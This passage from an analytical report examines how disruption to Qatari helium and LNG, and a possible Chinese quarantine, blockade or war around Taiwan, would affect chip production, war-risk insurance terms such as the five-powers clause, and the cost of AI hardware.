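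Asian chipmakers now depend on the United States instead of Qatar. American helium avoids Hormuz, but an accident at a major American plant or an export restriction could affect Taiwan, South Korea and Japan at the same time.

### Taiwan's LNG

Qatar supplied between a quarter and a third of Taiwan's LNG in the years before the war, about 6 million tonnes a year or seven large cargoes a month. Taiwanese rules require importers to keep about 11 days' supply in storage, and the government plans to raise this to 14 days in 2027.

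Taiwan's stored gas would last 11 days if all deliveries stopped, but about 39 days (11 ÷ 0.28) if only one supplier, providing 28% of deliveries, stopped and was not replaced. Tankers that had left Qatar before the war were still arriving in the first two weeks of March. CPC, the state oil and gas company, therefore had more than a month to find other cargoes, and a tanker from Australia takes only about ten days to reach Taiwan.

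Taiwan's CPC had hoped to receive Qatari gas again from early September if the strait reopened (Liu, 2026, *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by September*). The truce failed in July, and Qatar later extended its suspension of deliveries into November and early December (The National, 2026, *Qatar extends LNG force majeure as Hormuz disruption threatens winter supply*). Qatari LNG exports stayed very low in October even as Gulf oil shipments recovered. Insurance may explain part of the difference, because a premium of 10% of the ship's value would equal almost half the value of a gas carrier's cargo, a much larger share than for an oil supertanker.

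Little evidence suggests that Taiwan ran seriously short of gas. In late July, with the strait closed again, state-owned CPC was still able to suspend spot purchases from Papua New Guinea, which planned to close Taiwan's representative office there, according to Focus Taiwan's *Diplomatic spat sees CPC halt spot LNG purchases from Papua New Guinea* (2026). In September CPC raised the price of gas for power generators by 5.83% and left it unchanged for households and industry, Focus Taiwan's *Natural gas prices to consumers, industry to remain unchanged* (2026) reported. Gas produces nearly half of Taiwan's electricity, so this would add roughly 3% at most to the cost of generating power. That was a single month's change, however, and CPC can absorb losses, so its prices may not reflect its full costs.

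No company has reported gas or electricity rationing at a chip plant. TSMC alone uses nearly a tenth of Taiwan's electricity, and serious rationing seems unlikely given the island's record technology exports in October.

European and Asian importers were competing for the same cargoes in October, and the world's largest LNG buyer still expected the disruption to Qatari supply to last into the winter (The National, *World's top LNG buyer sees Qatar supply disruption persisting into winter*, 2026). Even QatarEnergy was buying American LNG, and a deal with the Australian producer Woodside made it the largest buyer of US gas (Gnana, *QatarEnergy turns to US LNG with Woodside deal*, 2026).

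In the longer term, Taiwan plans to buy gas from Alaska. In October the economics ministry confirmed that CPC would invest up to $4.4 billion in an Alaskan LNG project and buy 6 million tonnes a year once production begins (Focus Taiwan's *CPC to invest up to US$4.4 billion in Alaska LNG project* (2026)). That would roughly replace what Qatar used to supply. The ministry pointed to the direct route across the Pacific, according to Enerdata's *Taiwan will invest USD4.4bn in the Alaska LNG project* (2026). The route avoids Hormuz, the Strait of Malacca and the South China Sea, but the tankers would still have to unload on Taiwan's west coast, facing China.

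### The neon shortage of 2022

Chipmakers had faced a similar supply disruption four years earlier. Neon makes up most of the gas in the lasers that print many chip circuits, and two Ukrainian companies, in Mariupol and Odesa, purified about half of the world's chip-grade neon. Both stopped work after Russia invaded in February 2022. Neon prices rose severalfold, but chipmakers kept producing by drawing on their stocks while suppliers in China and South Korea expanded.

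The neon shortage led South Korea to diversify its suppliers and produce more of its own neon, according to EMSNow's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*. Chip plants also invested in recycling their neon. Both responses are harder with helium. Large plants that separate oxygen from air for steelmaking can also capture the small amounts of neon in it, so a country with a steel industry can start its own production. Commercial helium comes from particular gas fields, and neither Taiwan nor South Korea has a significant one. Neon can also be stored in ordinary cylinders, and a chip plant needs so little that an airline could deliver it.

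The chipmakers' own ports stayed open in both 2022 and 2026. The two shortages show how the industry copes with losing a supplier, but not how it would cope if it couldn't receive deliveries.

### What a blockade of Taiwan would remove

The substitutes that worked in 2026 differ in how much they depend on shipping.

| What helped in 2026 | Helium | LNG | In a blockade of Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
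| Recycling | TSMC recovers 80–90% | None, because power stations burn the gas | Continues while the plants have electricity |
| Stocks on the island | About two months or more | About 11 days | Run down with no new deliveries |
| Stocks abroad | Caverns in Texas and Germany | Storage in other importing countries | Out of reach |
| Other sellers | Mainly the United States | Australia, the United States and others | Willing to sell but unable to deliver |
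| Paying more than other buyers | Worked | Worked | No help if ships stay away |

TSMC's estimate that its helium would last two months presumably already allows for recycling. An advanced wafer spends three months in the factory, so if TSMC kept starting wafers at the normal rate, it would run out of helium before it finished those started on the first day. It could start no new wafers and save the helium for those closest to completion, which would add some weeks of output. Gas would run short much sooner, so the power supply would probably limit production before helium did.

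Ships from the United States could still reach South Korea by staying well to the east of Taiwan, and a halt to Taiwanese purchases would leave more helium for other buyers. Samsung and SK Hynix could therefore keep making high-bandwidth memory, but the stacks would pile up in South Korea until flights to Taiwan resumed or another company could package them.

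## What insurers already exclude or limit around Taiwan

A shipowner can send a ship to Taiwan on an ordinary annual war policy without notifying the insurers or paying an additional premium. TT Club's *Listed Area* (2026) reproduces the Joint War Committee's latest list, dated 16 September 2026, which includes no waters near Taiwan or China. The closest listed coast is Russia's, about 2,000 kilometres to the north. Insurers have been far more cautious about factories and warehouses on the island. Standard war policies for ships would also end worldwide if China and the United States went to war.

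### Traffic during the Chinese exercises

China's large exercises since 2022 have delayed ships and aircraft without closing Taiwan's main ports. In August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taipei, China held four days of live-fire drills in six zones around the island. The zones were very close to Kaohsiung, Keelung and other major ports, and Taiwan's port authority suggested that ships take other routes, according to UK P&I Club's *Chinese Military Drills* (2022). MarineLink's *China's Military Drills Near Taiwan Disrupt Key Shipping Lanes* (2022) reported that some ships sailed east of the island instead of through the Taiwan Strait, which added about half a day, while tankers and container ships still docked normally.

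The detour's extra half day would cost a $150 million container ship, like the one in the Red Sea calculation, about $80,000 at October 2026 fuel prices, or 0.05% of its hull value. If insurers had charged passing ships much more than that, owners would have taken the detour.

In April 2023 China announced a campaign to inspect ships in the Taiwan Strait and briefly closed an area north of Taiwan, according to Splash247's *Insurers take fright as tensions rise in the Taiwan Strait*. Lloyd's List's *China military drills around Taiwan test shipping's nerves* reported that merchant ships kept sailing through the exercise zones during China's 2024 drills. *Timeline* (Jiang, 2026), a chronology in the state newspaper China Daily, lists two more exercises in 2025, Strait Thunder-2025A in April and Justice Mission 2025 in late December.

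China fired dozens of rockets towards Taiwan in the December exercise (Lee and Lee, 2025, *China Winds Down Largest-Ever Maritime War Games Near Taiwan*). Ships slowed down or waited outside the firing zones during the day and then arrived in bunches, according to the Philippine newspaper Daily Tribune (2025). Insurers were treating the strait as a higher-risk corridor during the drills, according to a shipping website cited by the newspaper. The exercise affected 857 flights and more than 100,000 travellers, according to Taiwan Security Monitor, a research project at George Mason University. Airlines cancelled about 74 domestic flights to Kinmen and Matsu, Taiwanese islands close to the Chinese coast.

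Chinese activity increased again in autumn 2026. Taiwan's coast guard accused its Chinese counterpart of harassing ships off the island's east coast and asserting a "fictional jurisdiction" there, according to Reuters' *Taiwan Says China Harassing Shipping With East Coast Patrol* (2026). *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't* (Yang, 2026) attributes the wider surge of October and November to several overlapping operations rather than a single coordinated exercise. The Joint War Committee had not issued a new list by late November.

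### Why underwriters stayed calm

Neil Roberts, the committee's secretary, explained its reasoning to the columnist Elisabeth Braw during the 2022 exercise. The committee's security advisers had found no real signs, such as a media blackout, that China was preparing to attack. Roberts thought it would be "an overreaction" to make owners notify insurers, and sometimes pay more, when no one had clearly threatened or damaged a merchant ship. Braw's *Shipping Is Staying Cool About Taiwan* (2022) adds that underwriters were also reassured by signs that China had planned the exercise well before Pelosi's visit.

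Earlier that year, the committee had acted before any fighting began, listing Russian and Ukrainian waters on 15 February 2022, the day after Russia announced it was withdrawing troops from Ukraine's border. Its decision not to list Taiwan six months later was therefore some evidence that its advisers expected no attack. They may get less warning in future. Taiwan's military acknowledged in December 2025 that China now needs less time to turn routine training into a large exercise, according to Taiwan Security Monitor.

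The committee's current listing of Venezuela suggests one way western Pacific waters could be added to the list. The Lloyd's Market Association says it worries less about attacks there than about seizures and detentions, so Chinese boardings could lead to a listing even if no one fired a shot. In the days before the December 2025 exercise, the Chinese coast guard rehearsed boarding and seizing ships in the shipping lanes off eastern Taiwan, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Special Report, December 31, 2025* (2025).

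The committee also listed several Gulf countries in March 2026 because they had American bases, which made them targets for Iran. Japan and South Korea have American bases too, so if the committee applied the same reasoning to a confrontation between China and the United States, shipowners could face war premiums at the ports that supply the memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix.

### Chip plants and warehouses

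After its losses in Ukraine, Lloyd's of London, the insurance market whose syndicates write much of the world's war cover, announced in September 2022 that it would model a conflict between China and Taiwan, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Lloyd’s plots war games; won’t miss Russia-Ukraine style risks again* (2022). By August 2023 Lloyd's underwriters were raising rates and reducing cover for Taiwan, according to Claims Journal's *Lloyd’s of London Leads Insurers Tightening Taiwan Cover as Conflict Risks Rise*. One American insurer was preparing to exclude ships sailing to Taiwanese waters from its cover.

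Insurers tightened cover most for property on land. Companies usually insure factories against war by adding political violence cover to their property policies. InsuranceAsia News reported in August 2023 that some insurers excluded Taiwan from this cover altogether, while most limited their total exposure there to $10–25 million each. A large advanced chip plant costs about $20 billion, so covering it in full would take 800 insurers at $25 million each. About six complete AI racks also cost $25 million.

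Political risk insurance, which covers losses such as confiscation by a government, also became expensive. One source told Insurance Insider's *China-Taiwan* (2023) that the price in the region had risen from 0.35% for a 15-year risk to 1.75–2% a year for a one-year risk. At 2%, insuring a $20 billion plant would cost $400 million a year. TSMC could afford that, but many insurers had stopped taking on Taiwanese risks at any price. Brokers and underwriters said reinsurers had driven much of the withdrawal by repeatedly asking insurers how much Taiwanese exposure they had.

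These figures are three years old, but the market was still tightening in June 2024, when InsuranceAsia News reported that demand for political violence cover in Asia was growing while reinsurers were offering less.

TSMC cannot move its plants and earns enough to operate them without war insurance, though its shareholders or the Taiwanese state would bear the loss if missiles destroyed one. Companies that can choose where to keep their stock have more reason to worry about the lack of cover. A cloud company with 100 complete racks waiting in Taiwan for a flight would have about $400 million at risk, and its cargo war cover would not begin until the racks were on board. Even if each insurer offered the top limit of $25 million, the company would need 16 of them to cover the racks in the warehouse.

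In 2023, a Lloyd's market source told Reuters that insurers had also raised war-risk rates for aircraft and reduced cover for confiscation. Lessors were then still trying to recover the value of aircraft left in Russia. A leasing company with less confiscation cover has more reason to keep its aircraft from staying overnight in Taipei during a crisis.

### Why marine insurers think they can limit their losses

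Marine insurers told Insurance Insider that ships leave Taiwanese ports much faster than they left Ukraine's, so fewer would be there when a conflict began. The effect of port stays is easy to calculate:

ships in port = arrivals per day × days each ship stays

Taiwan's ports receive roughly 100 ships a day. If each stayed for a day and a half, 150 would be in port at any time, worth $7.5 billion at an average of $50 million per ship. If each stayed for five days, there would be 500 ships worth $25 billion.

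Insurers also expect to raise their prices quickly. Once the committee listed Taiwanese or Chinese waters, they could charge an additional premium on every call. At 1% of hull value, 100 calls a day by $50 million ships would bring in $50 million a day. That income would be much lower if few ships came, and traffic through Hormuz fell by 95% in four days.

The first days would be the riskiest for insurers. In a crisis involving China, a notice of new listed areas would take effect after about four days. Until then, insurers would cover ships in Taiwan at the annual price. If China mined or closed the harbour approaches on the first morning, owners could not use those days to get their ships out. Because owners do not have to report voyages to unlisted waters, insurers might not know straight away which of the ships they covered were there. In September 2023 Frédéric Denèfle, then president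 of the International Union of Marine Insurance, said the industry had no full estimate of the most it could lose from ships trapped around Taiwan.

In January 2023 Lloyd's sought a wider estimate by asking its syndicates what they would lose in three scenarios written by the broker CHC Global. China would impose a naval quarantine in the first, seize outlying islands in the second and try to take Taiwan by force in the third. Patrick Tiernan, Lloyd's chief of markets, said the first two would each cost the market about as much, after reinsurance, as a mid-sized American hurricane. The third would cost more, but less than a repeat of the 2005 hurricanes Katrina, Rita and Wilma. Tiernan said the market could absorb any of the scenarios, but worried that insurers had built up a large exposure for little premium.

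The estimates are rough. Global Reinsurance reported an "astonishing" divergence of views in the syndicates' answers and said political risk underwriters struggled to reach any consensus. In the worst case, insurers would avoid many marine claims, because the five-powers clause would cancel their war cover if American forces joined the fighting.

### The five-powers clause

The clause dates from the start of the Cold War. *Revisiting the five powers war risk exclusion* (Kilpatrick, 2024) reports that by 1949, insurers in London and New York had announced that their war cover for ships would end automatically if war broke out between any two of France, Great Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union. The chairman of the US Maritime Commission told Congress that insurance companies could not pay for the losses of a world war, given the scale of enemy action and the value of the ships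 and goods exposed to it.

China was not on that list when its troops fought American troops in Korea, so the fighting did not end anyone's cover. Insurers added China in 1959, in a version that also included all of NATO and the Warsaw Pact. By 1963 they had cut the list to the present five countries.

The Swedish Club's 2026 wording has two separate provisions. Under the first, all war cover ends if any two of the five go to war with each other, "whether there be a declaration of war or not". This applies worldwide, whether or not the insurers have given notice. A ship that hit a mine in the Black Sea the next day would have no war cover, even though the mine was unrelated to the new war.

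The second provision excludes losses that arise from the outbreak of war. It applies to the cause of the loss, so it would protect insurers if a ship were hit in the opening attack and the owner argued that the policy was still in force. The wording also prevents cover from starting if war breaks out after underwriters accept a voyage but before it begins.

A war between China and Taiwan would not end cover under either provision, because Taiwan is not one of the five powers. A war between China and Japan would not end it either, as long as the other four powers stayed out. Insurers could still list the waters, raise their rates or give notice of cancellation, but existing policies would pay for war damage in the meantime. Cover would end once American, British or French forces were fighting Chinese forces. A war that China and Russia fought on the same side would not end cover unless one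 of the other three powers joined against them.

War cover also ends, even without a great-power war, for any ship that a government requisitions. Taiwan might requisition its own merchant fleet to bring in fuel. The Swedish Club's clauses also exclude any loss from nuclear, chemical, biological or electromagnetic weapons, whoever uses them.

### What counts as an outbreak of war

No British or American court has ruled on the clause, so lawyers have to argue from disputes over similar words in other contracts. One such dispute arose from the fighting between Japan and China in 1937, when neither country had declared war. A shipowner cancelled a charter to a Japanese company under a clause that applied if war broke out involving Japan. The British Foreign Office would not say that a state of war existed, but in 1939 the English Court of Appeal decided for the owner. It held that the words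 meant what businesspeople would understand by them as a matter of common sense, whatever governments or international lawyers called the fighting.

The Swedish Club's clause is also subject to English law, so a Chinese description of a blockade as law enforcement, or an American denial of being at war, would not settle whether it applies. Kilpatrick concludes that the clause requires substantial and continuing physical fighting between at least two of the five governments.

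Coast guard boardings would fall well short of that standard, even if the Chinese coast guard seized an American ship without a fight. The owner's war policy would stay in force and cover seizure, but insurers might refuse to pay if China had detained the ship under customs or quarantine rules.

Limited exchanges of fire are harder to classify. An English appeal judge, discussing the attacks of 11 September 2001, thought acts of war could occur without a war. By that reasoning, a Chinese and an American warship could exchange missiles and withdraw without ending anyone's cover. But repeated clashes would strengthen the insurers' case that war had broken out.

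Two arbitrations show how wide the range of conflicts is that may or may not count as war. In 1951, New York arbitrators decided that the United States was involved in a war in Korea, where it had sent more than 90% of the United Nations force's 160,000 troops. They gave no weight to President Truman's denial. In 1999, companies that had hired German ships tried to cancel the charters after a month of NATO bombing in Yugoslavia, in which Germany took part. Most of the arbitrators thought the campaign was not a war, but one disagreed. An American air and naval campaign against a Chinese blockade could also last a month, but heavy losses on both sides would make it look much more like Korea.

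Judging by an American ruling, malware in the computers of a port or chip plant would probably not be treated as the outbreak of a war unless armed attacks came with it. The drug company Merck suffered heavy losses in 2017 from NotPetya, malware that Western governments blamed on Russia, and its insurers refused to pay because the policy excluded hostile or warlike action. In 2023 a New Jersey appeal court held that the exclusion did not apply to an attack on a non-military company, whoever was behind it. The ruling concerned a property policy under American law, so an English court would not have to follow it.

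American courts have held that war, in an insurance policy, means hostilities between governments or bodies that act as governments. If China's maritime militia, whose crews work on fishing boats, attacked American ships, insurers would have to show that Beijing was responsible to treat the attack as war. Supplying arms would be less likely to count as war. The United States, Britain and France have armed Ukraine since 2022, and insurers have continued to sell war cover for ships in the Black Sea.

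Because the clause takes effect without notice, an owner might learn only in court whether a ship was insured on the day it sank. The owner would argue that war had not yet broken out, and the insurer that it had. The 1937 dispute took two years to reach a decision on appeal. Insurers could limit the period of doubt by also giving seven days' notice of cancellation, but a ship could be lost during those seven days.

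### The day the clause takes effect

In a great-power war, ships would keep their ordinary insurance, as the table shows, but would lose their war cover wherever they were.

| Type of cover | After war breaks out between two of the five powers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary hull and machinery policy | Continues for storms, groundings and other accidents |
| Ordinary club liability cover | Continues for accidents unrelated to war |
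| Hull war cover | Ends at once, worldwide |
| Ordinary cargo policy | Continues, without war cover |
| Cargo war cover on the standard 2009 clauses | Continues for goods already on board |
| Aircraft hull war and war liability cover | Ends at once, or after the next landing for aircraft in flight |

The mutual war-risk clubs, in which shipowners insure each other against war, would not fill the gap, because their rules include the same exclusion and automatic termination. Owners who had never sent a ship to Asia could be in breach of their loan agreements, which usually require war cover. Some charters would also become cancellable, because a standard clause published by the shipping association BIMCO in 2004 lets the parties cancel if war breaks out between any of the five powers. A tanker bringing Australian gas to Japan, or a ship taking American helium to South Korea, could lose its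 war cover and its charter on the same day, even far from the fighting.

Owners and insurers would dispute claims for ships already trapped in Taiwan. Suppose a Chinese blockade had held a ship in Kaohsiung for five months when American forces joined the war. Under a standard twelve-month clause, the owner would have to wait another seven months before claiming a total loss. In the case about the aircraft left in Russia, the High Court accepted that an insurer must pay if the danger took hold before the cover ended, which would favour the owner. The insurers could reply that the war between China and the United States had kept the ship there, and that the policy excluded losses arising from that war.

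### Cargo and aircraft

The standard London war clauses for sea and air cargo contain no five-powers term. An importer could therefore have valid war cover on servers aboard a ship whose own war cover had ended. Cargo war cover without this term may be less common in the United States. In January 2023, five months after the exercises that followed Pelosi's visit, the American Institute of Marine Underwriters published a five-powers exclusion that its members could add to cargo and other marine policies. The institute warned that claims from such a war could exceed the whole industry's resources. American insurers write little hull war cover but a good deal of cargo war cover, so American buyers of AI hardware need to check whether their policies include the exclusion.

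War cover on the goods would be of little use if the aircraft could not fly. Airlines' war policies, unlike the cargo clauses, contain the five-powers term. A freighter flying from Taipei to Los Angeles when war broke out could finish the flight insured, but aircraft on the ground, whether loading at Taoyuan or parked in Frankfurt or Dallas, would lose their war cover immediately. Because regulators and leasing companies require war cover, most of the airlines that carry AI hardware would have to stop flying, even on routes far from Taiwan, until governments or insurers provided new cover.

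## A quarantine or blockade of Taiwan

China could restrict Taiwan's trade through coast guard inspections, a naval blockade, or open war with the United States. War-risk insurance would probably remain available during inspections. During a blockade, shipowners could get it only on some days, at a cost of several percent of hull value. A war between China and the United States would end this coverage worldwide. Even a high premium would add only a few percent to the price of AI hardware. Closed airspace and power shortages in Taiwan would disrupt supply much more.

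A blockade is an act of war, and international law requires the blockading state to announce it and apply it to ships of every country, but a quarantine can be selective. Admiral Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, said at an event held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that Chinese officials would avoid the word "blockade" because it implies that Taiwan is a foreign state (CSIS, *Report Launch*, transcript, 2025). He thought China could call its operation a quarantine however military it became.

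### Coast guard inspections

The Chinese coast guard began patrolling east of Taiwan in June 2026. Chinese state media announced that the first patrol inspected 198 foreign merchant ships in four days and issued "corrective notices" to three, according to *Threats to Maritime Trade are Spreading to the Indo-Pacific*, from the British defence institute RUSI. RUSI stressed that these ships were passing Taiwan, not calling there. Inspectors in Istanbul managed about ten ships a day under the Black Sea grain agreement, while the Chinese figure works out at about 50 a day, so the officers cannot have boarded many of the ships, and most of the inspections were probably radio calls.

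On 1 July, Taiwan told its ships off the east coast to ignore any Chinese demand to board them and promised to intervene if necessary (Jackson and Blanchard, *China Launches Coast Guard Patrol East Of Taiwan Despite International Pushback*, 2026). China sent a second patrol on 4 July. The patrols were still under way on 30 November, when a Chinese coast guard spokesperson described them as routine law enforcement (People's Daily, *China Coast Guard patrols waters east of Taiwan Island*, 2026).

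A real quarantine would go further than the patrols. A CSIS study from 2024 described one version that targets a single port and another that covers the whole island. Coast guard and militia crews would board ships without opening fire and take any that refused inspection to the Chinese mainland. The Joint War Committee did not list the waters as high-risk during the first six months of patrols, but it probably would after a few seizures. Premiums might stay at a few tenths of a percent of hull value, because insurers would expect ships to be detained rather than sunk and could contest some claims under their customs and quarantine exclusions.

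Shipowners bound for Taiwan could avoid most of the risk by letting Chinese inspectors aboard. Their ships would arrive late but insured, and China would gain control over Taiwan's trade without stopping it. Inspectors could let grain through and delay fuel. If they turned back one LNG tanker in four, Taiwan's 11 days of stored gas would last about 44 days.

Passing ships could go around the listed waters, so they would have little reason to pay for cover there. But the patrols are east of Taiwan, in waters that ships used as a detour during earlier exercises, so owners who wanted to avoid inspectors would have to send their ships farther out into the Pacific. Japanese and South Korean ports would stay open, with insurance at ordinary rates.

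Coast guard ships cannot inspect aircraft, so accelerators could keep leaving Taoyuan airport throughout a quarantine at sea unless China also announced live firing or threatened airlines. The danger to AI hardware in a quarantine comes from disruption to the fuel supply, which would take weeks to develop.

### Taiwan's escort drills and sea corridors

Taiwan's government simulated a Chinese quarantine in a tabletop exercise in June 2026. Afterwards President Lai Ching-te ordered better coordination at sea, better communication with merchant ships and more drone reconnaissance, according to Focus Taiwan's *Lai orders stronger maritime resilience after China quarantine drill* (2026).

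In August, Taiwan's navy and coast guard held their first joint anti-blockade drill. MarineLink's *Taiwan Holds Anti-Blockade Naval Drill* (2026) reported that a minesweeper cleared a channel and led a simulated merchant ship to port under escort. The drill used two ports on the east coast and included protecting the cargo as it moved inland, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan Navy, Coast Guard hold first joint anti-blockade drill* (2026).

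A corridor from Japan would suit those ports. Yonaguni, the westernmost Japanese island, is about 110 kilometres from Taiwan. Japanese and Taiwanese territorial waters cover some 45 kilometres of that, leaving about 65 kilometres of open sea, which a ship would cross in two and a half hours at 14 knots. Food, helium and tank containers of chemicals could come this way, but LNG tankers would still have to sail round to the terminals on the west coast.

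Foreign governments have prepared less. *Maritime issues need framework for a crisis* (Yeh, 2026) reports that speakers at a sea lane conference in October 2026 called for international arrangements to protect shipping before a crisis starts. RUSI notes that the Middle East and Indian Ocean have three major centres that pass warnings between navies and merchant ships. Asia has one, in Singapore, with a mandate limited to crime. Without a centre with a wider mandate, an owner deciding whether to send a ship to Kaohsiung, or an underwriter deciding what to charge, would have to rely on rumour and competing statements from Beijing and Taipei.

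### A military blockade

A blockade would probably begin with an exclusion zone. In CSIS's scenarios, China announces that every ship entering the zone must first stop at a Chinese port for approval, and that its forces may seize or attack those that do not. China enforces the order with submarines, mines or missiles.

The Joint War Committee added more of the Gulf to its list of high-risk areas three days after the Iran war began, and it would have as little reason to wait if Taiwan were blockaded. Shipowners would then have to agree terms with insurers for each voyage. In Hormuz, insurers charged up to 10% of a ship's value in March and at times withdrew their quotes (Caixin, *Hormuz Insurance Crunch Sends Shipping Costs Soaring*, 2026). When attacks resumed in July, some underwriters advised shipping companies to pause voyages through the strait (Saul and Jones, *Some War Insurers Advise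 Shipowners to Pause Hormuz Voyages After Attacks*, 2026). By November, insurers had reportedly charged as much as 20% for some Black Sea voyages (Owens, *Black Sea war cover now costs more than WWII Atlantic convoys did*, 2026). Cover for Taiwan would probably fluctuate in the same way, with prices of 5–20% and days when no insurer offered any.

Most owners would keep their ships away from Taiwanese ports whatever the price. Passing ships would move well to the east, adding perhaps a day or two to a voyage between Southeast Asia and Japan. China would have reason to let them pass, since its ports depend on the same traffic. The law of blockade also forbids closing an international strait to ships that are not bound for the blockaded territory.

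Airlines would stop flying to Taiwan within hours if China fired missiles near the island or included aircraft in its order, and accelerator exports would end that day. Japanese ports would be safer, and much busier because ships that refused to sail to Taiwan could unload there. South Korean memory could still go to other customers, but not to TSMC.

### The CSIS wargames

Cancian's *Lights Out?* (2025), written with Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham, describes the design and results of 26 war games that CSIS ran on a blockade of Taiwan set in 2028. In 21 games, the organisers fixed how far each side would escalate. China's levels ran from coast guard boardings, through submarines and mines, to open attacks on ships and then a war that included strikes on Taiwan and American forces. The levels for Taiwan and the United States ran from Taiwan defending only the waters near its coast to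 American strikes on the Chinese mainland. In the other five games, the players decided for themselves when to escalate.

Each turn represented a week, and the games with fixed levels covered 20 weeks. The team first estimated which merchant ships Taiwan and the United States could send, then how many would get through, and then how the cargo would affect Taiwan's electricity supply and economy.

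Natural gas ran out after about 10 days in every scenario. Without new deliveries, coal lasted seven weeks and oil lasted 20. At the launch event, the team gave slightly longer times, with coal running out in week nine and oil in week 26. Electricity production fell to 20% of its normal level once the coal ran out and to 16% once the oil did. Mark Cancian said 20% would be enough only for emergency services, which would leave nothing for industry. Food did not run short.

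The period between the loss of gas and the loss of coal matters most for chip production. Without gas, electricity production would fall to roughly half its normal level within two weeks, and TSMC's normal use would be about a fifth of what remained. The government could keep TSMC's plants running for about a month if it cut off other users. Once electricity production fell to 20% of normal, the plants would need half of it. Fox News reports that Singleton and Montgomery of the think tank FDD expect leaders to have to choose between powering hospitals and powering chipmakers within weeks.

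Taiwan on its own could defeat China's coast guard and militia, but not the Chinese navy. When China used submarines and mines and the United States supplied only munitions, 40% of the ships heading for Taiwan were lost. If every voyage carried that risk, insurers would need a premium of at least 40% of hull value to break even. For a $250 million LNG tanker, that is $100 million, nearly twice the value of its cargo. A ship would have about a one in five chance of surviving three inbound trips (0.6³ ≈ 0.22).

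American escorts improved the outcome, but with heavy losses. In one game, foreign ships unloaded in Japan, and vessels controlled by the United States and Taiwan carried the goods along the Japanese islands and across from Yonaguni. Electricity production fell to a low of 35% of normal in a week when no cargo arrived, then recovered fully by week 20. Together, Taiwan and the United States lost more than 100 merchant ships, dozens of warships and hundreds of aircraft.

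The team also calculated what an airlift could do. It took the daily supplies per person of the Berlin Airlift of 1948–49, about 3.65 pounds, and multiplied them by Taiwan's population:

3.65 pounds × 23.6 million people ≈ 43,000 short tons, or 39,000 tonnes, a day

Delivering that would take 860 flights a day, with an average load of 45 tonnes. FlightGlobal gives the maximum load of a C-17, the main American military transport, as 36 tonnes, so an airlift using only C-17s would need almost 1,100 flights a day. Keeping to 860 would require larger aircraft to carry some of the cargo. The operation would occupy nearly all of America's long-range transport aircraft, require bases in Japan, and fail if China attacked it. It would keep people alive, but the economy would collapse because aircraft cannot carry LNG.

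The return flights of an airlift that China tolerated could carry out every finished accelerator on the island. Taoyuan's exports averaged about 2,300 tonnes a day in its record month, which would fill 6% of the space on aircraft that would otherwise fly back empty. With electricity at 20%, however, TSMC could make few new accelerators.

### What the games assume about insurers

The CSIS games cannot show whether insurers would stop Taiwan's trade, because every scenario begins with China announcing the exclusion zone and the major shipping companies halting most of their traffic. No player set a premium or refused to quote one. The number of ships that would sail came from estimates of what the two governments could requisition, hire or buy.

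Tang cites war games as evidence that merchant ships would begin to divert within 72 hours. The CSIS games moved in weekly steps, so they could not have measured a change over three days. Other war games used to assume instead that naval escorts would be enough to keep commercial ships sailing, according to RUSI's *Gulf War III is a Warning*, which also says that the American offer of escorts and insurance in the Gulf in March 2026 had little early effect.

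*Lights Out?* recommends that the United States and Taiwan prepare guarantees, subsidies or reinsurance to replace or supplement commercial cover for ships and aircraft. That is a reasonable precaution, but the games did not compare blockades with and without government insurance, so they give no estimate of how many more ships would sail if governments provided it. Their loss rates are more useful, because they give underwriters a starting point for pricing a voyage and governments a starting point for estimating what they would owe if they insured the voyage themselves.

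### Open war with the United States

Two of the five games in which players could escalate freely ended with American missiles hitting the Chinese mainland and Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan. By then the five-powers clause would already have ended ships' war cover everywhere, and owners would need new policies, if anyone would sell them. RUSI expects insurers to plan for the worst case, with a listed area that extends far into the Pacific, south towards Australia and possibly into the Indian Ocean. It warns that cover might not be available in the first days, when nobody would know which countries were about to join the war.

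Ships bound for Taiwan would sail only under government orders. Passing ships would face a much longer detour, and some could not reach their destinations because the ports they served would be caught up in the war. The United States might also blockade Chinese ports, which handle a large part of Asia's container traffic. The CSIS study left out this possibility.

Japanese and South Korean ports would be less safe than in a blockade, because China might attack the American bases in both countries. South Korea also cannot trade overland, because its only land border is with North Korea. Its main cargo airport, Incheon, is roughly 400 kilometres from China's Shandong peninsula. The South Korean or Japanese government could insure flights across the North Pacific, well away from Taiwan, but airlines would still have to accept the danger at the airports.

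A wider war would remove the alternatives to Taiwan for AI hardware as well as Taiwan. Samsung's chip plants and nearly all production of high-bandwidth memory are in or near the area at risk, and TSMC's Arizona plants buy many of their specialised materials from Japan. In a blockade, American companies could try to combine Arizona wafers with Korean memory at packaging plants elsewhere, but in a wider war they might have no memory to combine with the wafers.

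### What a war premium would add to the price

The table applies war-risk premiums of 1%, 5% and 20% to three kinds of cargo. It uses the values from earlier sections: a $100 million ship handling 5,000 containers, racks costing $4 million each, and a $250 million LNG tanker with 70,000 tonnes of gas at $800 a tonne. Three further assumptions are that eight racks fit into a 40-foot container, that insurers charge the same rate on cargo as on hulls, and that a tonne of LNG contains 52 million British thermal units (MMBtu), the unit in which traders price gas.

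| | 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull premium per container | $200 | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| Cargo premium on eight AI racks worth $32 million | $320,000 | $1.6 million | $6.4 million |
| Both premiums, as a share of the racks' price | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Hull premium on the LNG tanker | $2.5 million | $12.5 million | $50 million |
| The same, per MMBtu of gas | $0.69 | $3.43 | $13.74 |
| The same, as a share of the gas price | 4.5% | 22% | 89% |

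Almost all the extra cost of the racks is the cargo premium, which buyers would also pay if the racks went by air. At a 5% premium, a data centre would pay about $200,000 more for each $4 million rack. Buyers who already wait months for delivery would accept that, and the 20% rate would probably not deter the richest of them.

Gas is more sensitive to hull premiums, but the higher price would add little to the cost of chips. A power station needs about 6.8 MMBtu of gas to generate a megawatt-hour at 50% efficiency, so a 5% hull premium would raise the cost of gas-fired electricity by about 2.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. Since gas supplies about half of Taiwan's electricity, the average cost would rise by 1.2 cents. If making an advanced wafer takes 5,000 kilowatt-hours, a generous allowance, the premium would add about $60 to the cost of a wafer that sells for $20,000.

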